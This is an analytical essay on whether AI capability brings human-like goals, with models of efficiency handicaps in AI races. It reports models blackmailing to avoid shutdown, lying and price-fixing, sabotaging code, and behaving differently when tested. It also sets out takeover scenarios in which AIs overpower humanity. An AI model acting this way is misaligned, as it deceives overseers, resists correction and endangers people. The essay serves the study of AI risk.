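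We can't build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but we can build AIs that use correct arithmetic for opposite purposes. One commenter gave the example of mapping software, which works equally well in a robot that rescues people and one that hunts them. Anyone who thinks morality is like arithmetic has to explain why morality would restrict an AI's purposes when arithmetic does not.

Armstrong's conclusion also doesn't follow from every failure of orthogonality. One reply suggested that intelligences with the wrong morality might crash or fail to improve, instead of converging on the right one. Designers would then keep some control over an AI's goals, but AIs with bad goals would be weak. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that the only practical ways to reach superintelligence, such as evolution or copying the smartest human minds, might severely limit the goals it could have. Designers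 could then choose only among the remaining goals. Armstrong later said that he wouldn't pretend the argument was strong and had posted it because he had never seen it put that way.

The argument is more useful than he claimed when it is applied to partial entanglement. Suppose that influence-seeking agents have a large and unavoidable advantage. Developers who wanted a very capable AI that cared about people could not get one by fixing their training methods. They could accept a less capable AI, or change the conditions that gave influence-seekers their advantage, for instance by preventing competition between AIs. If they could do neither, the only way left to control the outcome would be not to build the AI.

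## The view that competence brings human-like goals with it

Bundling is the view that whatever makes an AI competent also gives it human-like goals. It is appealing because the only general intelligence we know well is our own, and intelligent people don't devote their lives to goals like making paperclips. Its defenders disagree about why competence would bring human-like goals. Some think that anyone who understands enough will see what is worth wanting. Others think that intelligence can't work without values because the two evolved together. Still others think that an AI learning from human writing picks up human motives along with human skills. To refute the some-goals claim, the connection would have to hold for every highly capable agent and exclude every harmful goal, though a looser connection could still make harmful goals rare.

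### Reflecting on one's goals

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

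They then try using one sense of intelligence for both claims. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, and people who do this sometimes change them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the AI would escape control. A chess program may play superbly, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, including the computer it runs on.

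To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to step outside the game and consider what else affects its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon think an AI that could do this would have the wider kind of intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out which problem matters and may lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a hugely improved Go program that realizes it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why this program could never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

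Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider any of these thoughts. One is that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. This is false if "bad" means that the program wins fewer games, since the number of wins is one of the things that stay equal. It is true if "bad" means that the world contains less pleasure and more suffering, but the program's goal has nothing to do with pleasure or suffering.

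The same problem arises when an AI reflects on its final goal. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal judges by its present goal, as Gandhi does when he considers the pill, so it should nearly always keep that goal. Müller and Cannon's general similarly reconsiders which battles to fight but not whether to win the war. They also mention an adult who lets a small child win at chess. He puts something above winning, but only because he already cares whether the child enjoys the game.

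But people do seem to revise their final goals, so this reply has to explain why an AI would be different. Dung suggests our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Häggström suggests we change course easily because we don't know clearly what we want. A simpler explanation is that each of us has many conflicting desires, and we use some of these desires to judge the others. An AI with a similar mixture of goals might do the same. Reflection would then make its goals more consistent, but whether they became kinder would depend on which goals it started with.

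Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, but no such agent would exist if moral truths changed the goals of anyone clever enough to discover them.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A superintelligence might be motivated to behave well if there are objective moral truths and it could learn them, but this depends on a disputed view called moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The superintelligence would then have some motivation to behave well, but Häggström also requires that motivation to be strong enough to make it act. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists accepted or leaned towards the view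 that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" just to report what other people would say. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement. This is a strong reply because it separates the question of what to call the machine's statements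 from the question of what the machine would do.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) that sensitivity to ethical considerations may grow out of the same general learning that makes people good at understanding the world.

By nine months, infants can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and a few months later they can relate means to ends. They learn that others' wishes and beliefs can differ from their own, much as a foraging animal learns a map that isn't centred on itself. They watch how adults treat third parties and use this to decide whom to learn from. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. If an AI became ethically sensitive in a similar way, removing that sensitivity might seriously damage its ability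 to solve other problems.

Railton's evidence includes research on psychopaths, who tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. He accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities can be intelligent by ordinary measures and do well in the long term by exploiting others. But he thinks building a community that learns together takes different abilities from exploiting one. For example, self-driving cars that shared their driving data would learn to handle unfamiliar situations better than cars that each used their data for their own advantage.

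The some-goals claim doesn't require a dangerous agent to be good at every kind of cooperation, so the example of a successful Machiavellian is enough to support it. An AI could also pool what it learned with thousands of copies of itself without caring about anyone else. The deficits of psychopaths don't show that indifference to others causes poor planning, since a third factor could cause both.

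The mechanism also has a gap. Railton says that an AI without feelings could still respond to ethical considerations if it modelled other people's inner states and gave their goals intrinsic weight in its decisions. Learning to predict people teaches an AI to model their inner states, but it doesn't make the AI give their goals intrinsic weight, since a fraudster needs to model people as much as a nurse does. Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim a superintelligence would have to be moral, and Railton's argument is more plausible as a claim about what learning tends to produce.

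### Values that evolved with intelligence

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits the berries out, so the dislike corrects the mistake before it kills the animal. Heylighen thinks that human values grew out of a vast collection of such mechanisms. These mechanisms also direct attention, so an animal's vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest. On this view, evolution never produced a neutral intelligence that could have taken on any goal.

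Heylighen argues that any intelligence in the real world needs a similar filter, because no agent could work through every possible sequence of actions before consulting its values. He imagines a paperclip maximizer trying to eliminate all obstacles to its plans. These would include hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and sunspots, and the remedies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but the metal can rust.

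This is a version of the realizability challenge, and it is a good argument against a planner without shortcuts. But a planner doesn't need a complete list of obstacles, just as companies that make paperclips don't, and its shortcuts needn't come from human values. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, learned which moves to ignore from what helped it win. Heylighen distinguishes well-structured problems like chess from predicting markets or societies, where he thinks extra computing power helps much less. A paperclip maximizer may therefore need a great deal of experience to learn good shortcuts, but it doesn't follow that only an agent with human-like goals could learn them.

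Heylighen denies that evolved drives carry over to AI. Today's systems don't have to maintain themselves, and if the electricity fails, they simply stop. People select them for being useful, so he sees no reason for them to acquire the desire for dominance that competition produced in animals.

The comparison with evolution does support a more limited conclusion, that some goals are easier to learn from than others. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but largely by giving them more immediate desires, such as hunger and curiosity. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for finishing the game Minecraft will hardly ever receive a reward, so it learns faster if its designers also reward it for exploring and collecting resources. People like exploring and collecting resources too, but an agent can develop these goals without any concern for people.

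### Human characters in language models

The remaining explanation applies directly to large language models, which first learn to predict the next words in a huge collection of human writing. Heylighen argues that these models get their sense of what is relevant from human text and absorb human values with it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "wrong", because that is how people write. He thinks a model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, except perhaps if its training text included discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

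That exception reveals a weakness in the argument, because people also write about murderers, fraudsters and machines that take over the world. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account that includes these characters. Its authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a language model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A model that has learned to predict all kinds of text can therefore simulate many characters. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant, a stage called post-training. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what the system does.

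The character often seems to have human origins. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The character can also come from fictional machines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of an alien goal. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, and they think the model took it from stories about AI.

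Researchers who looked inside the models also found that patterns of activity representing a trait in human characters represent the same trait in the Assistant. Strengthening the pattern for secrecy or sycophancy makes the Assistant secretive or sycophantic. The pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may recognize patterns inherited from human text more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

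They are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. One view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. The opposite view is that the network is like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might stop. A third possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses between characters. If developers rewarded a system for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it, though its writing would still sound human.

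One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between an easy question about dice and a request for a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model had to predict what the user would say about how the coin landed. It predicted the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances across many variants of the test. So the preferences that post-training instilled also affected what the model wrote for the user. This could mean that the network itself had acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's character had influenced how the network wrote other speakers' words.

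### Changing a model's character

Experiments that change a model's behaviour test more directly whether competence brings human-like goals with it. The opposing view is that training can change what a system pursues without changing how capable it is. This is a stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of goals and capability are possible.

| Question | Prediction if goals are bundled | Prediction if goals are separable |
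|---|---|---|
| What can a capable model want? | Things that people, or characters they write about, might want | Whatever training happens to instil |
| What happens if training adds one harmful habit? | Related traits change too, or ability falls | The habit can appear alone, with ability intact |
| What happens if training removes harmful behaviour in one situation? | The character improves more generally | Behaviour may improve only in that situation |

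The best-known experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. Marks and colleagues recount that the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although the training had nothing to do with either. Training a model to give wrong answers to medical questions has a similar effect. Narrow training can also cause broad changes unrelated to morality. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

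Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would behave as the Assistant does in the training examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 97% probability to the Assistant being careful and helpful, and small probabilities to its being careless or malicious. A careful assistant would write insecure code without being asked 0.1% of the time, a careless one 20% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. If the user asked for insecure code, each of them would write it 90% of the time. The table shows how a single example should change the model's probabilities for the three characters.

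| Character of the Assistant | Before training | After insecure code nobody asked for | After insecure code the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and helpful | 97% | 10% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 1% |

Real training resembles this calculation only roughly, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to conclude that training is nothing more than this kind of updating. But the last column matches an experimental result. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

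Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity became stronger when training made the model broadly misaligned. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The training seems to have brought out the kind of character that the model could already portray.

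These results partly fit bundling, because the model's traits changed together and were traits that humans have. They also count against the idea that a present model's goal is separate from its other traits. But they don't show that competence depends on good goals, since malice is human-like too, and hiding a working vulnerability in a program takes about as much knowledge as preventing one. The results would support a link between competence and good character only if a malicious version of a model also did much worse on ordinary tests of ability, and emergent misalignment is a finding about behaviour, not about a loss of ability.

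Other observations make a general link between competence and human-like goals less likely. In a simulation where its task was to maximize a business's profits, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Human-like traits can also make an AI perform worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did, so developers who wanted a better player would have a reason to remove that trait.

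Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026, is about change in the other direction. The researchers tested models in fictional scenarios that allow misconduct, such as an AI agent blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed someone in up to 96% of cases. Training models to behave well in dilemmas similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. We would expect this if training can change behaviour in one kind of situation and leave the rest of the model's character unchanged.

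Indirect training worked better. In one set of examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model learned to give the user good advice. This reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs behaving well. Anthropic reports that this reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although the documents and stories were not much like the test. Anthropic had expected this to work partly because it thought the material would improve the model's general picture of what AIs are like.

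The improvement also persisted through further training. The researchers trained several versions of a small Claude model on different material, then gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at making them harmless. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout on the blackmail test, a test of adherence to the constitution and a broader assessment.

The persona account explains this contrast fairly well. Good advice and stories about admirable AIs are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, whereas a model may learn little more from examples close to the test than how to behave in the test. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 to the time of the study had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but this is less reassuring if a model can recognize tests. Hua and colleagues showed that training on documents alone can make a model behave differently when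 it is being tested. They trained a model on texts stating that it added certain labels to its code only during evaluations, and the model then added them when it could infer that it was being evaluated.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes misconduct outside the blackmail scenarios, with frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents. It also reports models coaching whistleblowers, which might come from a human-like concern about wrongdoing. So some of the misconduct may fit the view that competence brings human-like goals, but capability alone does not make the most capable models behave well.

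The link between competence and human-like goals may also weaken as models learn more of their skills from sources other than human text. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse human characters as long as it rewards things a helpful, knowledgeable person might do, because the model already has what it needs to act like one. Evidence on how much post-training adds to a model's abilities is mixed. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities.

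Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide to how models behave. They think the account could become much less useful if developers train AIs for very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories. People have written little about how it feels to run hundreds of factories at once, so an AI might become very good at the job through trial and error without learning much about what a person in that position would want.

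## How large a handicap the risk argument can bear

An agent with a harmful goal is a threat only if it is good enough at pursuing that goal. If the goal made the agent less efficient, for any of the reasons critics of strong orthogonality give, the danger would depend partly on how much efficiency the agent lost. An agent's efficiency handicap is how much less it achieves with the same resources because of its goal. An agent with a twofold handicap achieves half as much as a similar agent without one, so its relative efficiency is 0.5.

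In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how much efficiency matters. Christiano had assumed that efficiency had to approach 100% as the systems became more sophisticated, but Yudkowsky's standard is 95%, which allows a paperclip maximizer a permanent 5% handicap. Even if the required efficiency were only 50%, Christiano thought that 99% confidence in the thesis would be far too high, though he would call the thesis "very likely".

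They then discussed the handicap of an AI with human values, which Christiano considered the more likely exception to the thesis. Yudkowsky asked whether he agreed that a 5% handicap should not stop such an AI from colonizing other galaxies or winning a sudden race to take over the world, and that the AI should lose little even if AI improved slowly. Christiano replied that the loss would be "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He supported this with a simple model that applies equally to a harmful AI, because it doesn't depend on what either side wants.

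### A race between two projects

Christiano's model has two projects, and the more productive one takes over the world. He regarded this kind of race as the best case for the less efficient project. Each project's productivity depends partly on luck and follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical level.

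Let $e$ be the relative efficiency of the weaker project, and let $\sigma = \ln 2$. The difference between the logarithms of the two productivities also follows a bell curve. Its centre is at $\ln e$, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ because both projects are subject to luck. The weaker project wins if luck pushes the difference above zero, which has a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

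where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For $e = 0.5$, the number in brackets is about –0.71, and 24% of the curve lies below that.

A handicap matters more when there are more rivals, as Christiano noted, because the handicapped project has to beat the luckiest of them. He gave only the 48% figure in the table below. The others come from extending his model.

| Relative efficiency | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating nine equal rivals |
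|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 48% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% |

In both columns, a 5% handicap hardly changes a harmful AI's chance of winning, and a tenfold handicap leaves it little chance. A twofold handicap leaves it a serious chance against one rival but not against nine. However, the last column gives only one particular project's chance of winning. If nine harmful projects, each with a twofold handicap, compete against one safe project with no handicap, one of the harmful projects wins about 66% of the time.

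The results also depend on how much luck there is. If productivity typically varied by 10% instead of a factor of two, a 5% handicap would reduce the weaker project's chance against one rival to 35%. Christiano pointed out that luck averages out over time. Suppose the race lasts ten years, each project's luck changes independently every year, and the project with the higher average log productivity wins. A 5% handicap then leaves a 43% chance of winning, but a twofold handicap leaves about 1%.

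The model also assumes that the projects have equal resources. A company with twice as many computers could make up for a twofold handicap if its AI could use the extra computers as effectively as the first ones.

### How much time a handicap costs

Another way to judge a handicap is to ask how long progress in AI would take to cancel it out. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power every year. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, an AI with relative efficiency $e$ reaches that level later by

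$$t = \frac{\ln(1/e)}{\ln r} \text{ years.}$$

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that $r$ is about 6. A 5% handicap would then cause a delay of about ten days, a twofold handicap 4.6 months and a tenfold handicap about 15 months. These delays are illustrative, because $r$ is very uncertain. The paper's estimates for the three model families it used ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year.

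*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. A newer review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a yearly reduction of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one combines the data.

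| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement | Delay from a twofold handicap | Delay from a tenfold handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 2.0 months | 6.8 months |

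MIRI's estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the resources needed to reach a capability level fall after some AI has reached it. This is the relevant rate for a handicapped AI trying to catch up with the leaders. But part of that progress may come from training new models on the output of better ones, and not every project with a harmful AI would have access to such output.

The table also holds the handicapped project's computing power fixed, whereas leading developers have kept adding more. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their capability scale, from better algorithms and more computing power together. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 points. A project that improved as fast as its rivals would therefore trail them by about eight months with a tenfold handicap, and by two and a half months with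 a twofold one. Ho and colleagues also concluded from this trend that several leading companies were probably within a few months of one another, so a twofold handicap would be comparable to the existing gaps between developers.

But if computing power stopped growing, a handicap might last much longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that recent improvements in algorithms have mostly helped very large training runs. It gives an extreme model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if computing power is fixed. A handicapped AI might then never catch up.

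AI may now be speeding up AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. If $\ln r$ doubled for everyone, every delay in the table would be half as long. Shorter delays would help a handicapped AI less than they seem to, because its rivals would also get twice as much done in each month of their lead.

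### Beating other AIs and overpowering people

A delay matters if the AI has to outcompete another AI, because it then has to be efficient relative to that AI. But to overpower people who have no comparable AI on their side, it only has to reach some absolute level of capability, and it doesn't matter that a different goal would have let it get there sooner or with fewer computers.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that this level may not be superhuman. He thinks AIs with human-like skills would threaten civilization if they were trying to disempower humanity and there were about as many of them as there are people. Suppose that overpowering humanity takes the work of eight billion human-level AIs, and that a company's computers could run 40 billion. If a harmful goal made these AIs a quarter as efficient, they would still do the work of ten billion, which is enough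 to overpower humanity.

Now suppose that another company has equally good computers running 40 billion AIs that want to protect people. The harmful AIs are as capable as before, but the protective AIs can do four times as much work. A handicap too small to stop the harmful AIs from defeating people without AI help could now decide the outcome.

The absolute level of capability an AI needs to be dangerous isn't fixed, since people could raise it by securing their computers or by using AI tools that have no goals of their own. But the computing power needed to reach any given level keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that no government is monitoring. If training such a model with a harmful goal took ten times as much computing power, and the requirement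 fell sixfold each year, the handicap would delay that point by about 15 months. Governments might use those months well, but the handicap alone would only postpone the problem.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes how well a system performs, how much it costs and how soon its developers can build it. He describes a scenario in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that it gains a decisive advantage. A rival twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If the projects were otherwise equal, one with a twofold handicap would probably lose too, since even a delay of a few months would be too long.

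He contrasts this with a scenario in which billions of AIs come to dominate the world economy over several decades and no single AI has most of the power. A delay of a few months would then hardly matter, but small differences in cost and performance would have time to outweigh luck. A persistent 5% handicap might therefore matter more in the slow scenario than in the fast one.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* has its best case against the paperclip maximizer in this setting, because even a small compute penalty could decide a long enough competition. That would reassure people only if the harmful AI could not overpower them before it lost, and if the winners were safe.

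### When a handicap would defeat the argument

A large handicap on harmful goals could make the risk negligible, but only if strong AIs with safe goals were in place early enough and able to stop AIs with harmful goals.

The harmful AI's rivals need safe goals, because people are still in danger if a paperclip maximizer loses to an AI seeking unlimited influence. The rivals also have to be strong enough for the handicap to affect who wins. A safe AI with a hundredth of the harmful AI's computing power would probably lose even if the harmful AI had a tenfold handicap.

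The delays above can change which AI comes first. In one hypothetical case, a harmful AI with no handicap could overpower people six months before the first strong safe AI was ready. At a sixfold yearly rate, a tenfold handicap would instead put the safe AI about nine months ahead, while a twofold handicap would still leave the harmful AI about six weeks ahead.

Finally, the safe AIs would need the authority and the means to detect a harmful AI and cut off its computers or block its attacks. People might reasonably hesitate to give an AI such powers. Defence may also be harder than attack. If a handicap left each attack with only a 1% chance of success, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeded.

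A handicap could defeat the risk argument, but a critic can't establish this just by showing that strange goals are inefficient. Even a twofold handicap could meaningfully reduce the danger if the AI has strong, safe rivals, but without them an AI with a tenfold handicap could still be dangerous once it had enough resources.

### The same handicap on a safe AI

In the two-project model, a harmful AI with a twofold handicap beats an unhandicapped safe one 24% of the time. If the safe AI has the handicap instead, the harmful AI wins 76% of the time. If both have it, each is equally likely to win, and both take longer to become capable of overpowering people.

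Christiano considered the handicap mainly from this side. He said that the harm would be proportionally lower if the "good guys" were unlikely to lose anyway. Taking his other views into account, he put the harm from a 5% handicap at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that even slight coordination would avoid it. His estimate is reasonable for a handicap that small, but it doesn't show that the harm would be small if safe AIs were only a tenth as efficient.

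Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect safe AIs to have some handicap, whatever strong orthogonality implies: at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that aligned AIs won't. He thinks this does not necessarily justify pessimism about plans that rely on aligned AIs to compete with unaligned ones, because the gains from cutting corners may be small, in which case they would decide the outcome only in extremely intense competition. He also suggests that moderate time pressure might be best, with enough time to align AI systems but not enough for ruthless ones to exploit every small advantage.

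The handicap that comes from making an AI safe is often called the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, observed that researchers had discussed it widely without characterizing it formally, and proposed a geometric theory of it. The tax can come from safety training or from restrictions on what an AI may do, so it need not come from having good goals. Its source makes no difference to the race. However, developers could reduce a handicap caused by clumsy training, while one caused by the goal itself would remain.

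### Measuring the handicap

Researchers could estimate the handicap by training pairs of AIs with the same data, methods and computing power but different final goals. In a simulated economy, one AI's goal might be to make paperclips and the other's to keep the simulated inhabitants healthy. The researchers would give both AIs the same long tasks, such as running a mine or designing a machine, in situations where success served both goals. If the paperclip AI needed twice as much computing power to do equally well, its relative efficiency would be 0.5. Using the same tasks would separate the handicap of having a goal from the difficulty of achieving it.

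Current measures of capability would be only partly useful for measuring the handicap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal to compare frontier systems by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. This measure is designed not to depend on later reinforcement learning, so if the goals came from that stage, two AIs with very different goals could have the same loss.

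Ho and colleagues' scale, built from 38 benchmarks, comes closer because it includes models that have finished training. A tenfold handicap would lower an AI's score by about 0.39 points, the gap between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in their results, so it should be easy to detect. A 5% handicap would lower the score by less than 0.01 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from noise. Measurements on this scale could therefore rule out a handicap large enough to weaken the risk argument well before they could show whether Yudkowsky's 95% standard holds.

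The researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with much larger systems. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing power. A handicap due to goals might grow in the same way, or it might shrink towards zero, as Christiano's version of the thesis requires. He warned that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In his model, an AI that is 10% as effective as a single, otherwise equal rival would win about one race in a hundred, while an AI that is 0.0001% as effective would essentially never win.

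## Whether human-like goals would make a powerful AI safe

Suppose bundling is true, and anyone who builds a highly capable AI gets one with human-like goals. That would rule out paperclip maximizers, but people would still share the world with something that wanted the kinds of things people want and was much better at getting them.

There are reasonable grounds to think human-like goals would make a powerful AI safer. Most people feel some sympathy for others, dislike unfairness and would rather make a deal than fight. They also have many wants that they can fully satisfy, which affects whether seizing power is worth the risk. An AI might lawfully control 1% of the world's resources and have a 50% chance of seizing the rest, but lose what it has if it fails. A paperclip maximizer would try, because it would end up with 50% of the world's resources on average instead of 1%. An AI that needed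 less than 1% to satisfy all its wants would not try, because it would gain nothing by winning and might lose everything.

Some human wants have no such limit. A meal ends hunger, but someone who wants to be the richest or most admired person alive always has rivals to worry about. An AI with that ambition might attack even if it already had more than it could use.

### Peace through trade

Some recent proposals for peace with AIs rely on self-interest instead of sympathy. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. The company that owns an AI has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ even partly from the company's. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives people more reason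 to act first. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a promise never to switch AIs off would solve the problem, because AIs would have no reason to trust people to keep it. A court also couldn't enforce a treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other, because a breach would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a cure for a type of cancer.

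In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points and leaves the opponent with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Trade gives each side only 3 points a round but can continue as long as the peace lasts. After 1,667 rounds, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but this holds only if the agents are very patient. If each round counts for 0.05% less than the one before, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 rounds. If each round counts for 0.1% less, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 points, so attacking a peaceful opponent is always better. The same calculation applies to an AI that sees a 0.1% chance in every round that the arrangement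 will collapse.

Even for patient agents, peace is the best choice only if the other side is likely enough to keep it. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 points, an agent should keep the peace only if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000 points, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs legal rights would show them that people intended to cooperate.

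None of this requires human-like goals. In one example, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at every task, but computing power used to run repair robots can't be used to find primes. It therefore hires people to maintain its servers and pays them with things it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. Hiring people makes sense if the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, it does better to repair the servers itself, seize the world's power supply and let people die.

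In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), the essayist guive argues that peace could last even if human work became worthless. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and Alaska could not stop them. Guive argues that they don't mainly because taking it would make everyone else's property insecure. AIs that owned property might leave people's property alone for the same reason. A paperclip maximizer could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips.

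This protection would fail if one AI were stronger than everyone else combined, if AIs could coordinate so well that they didn't need property law, or if they could agree to respect only one another's property. Nineteenth-century Tasmania is the most plausible historical case guive can find in which seizing all of a group's property was rational. The native population had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no central authority for Europeans to negotiate with. The comparison suggests that people would be safer if AIs joined human society gradually than if a separate, much stronger society of AIs suddenly appeared.

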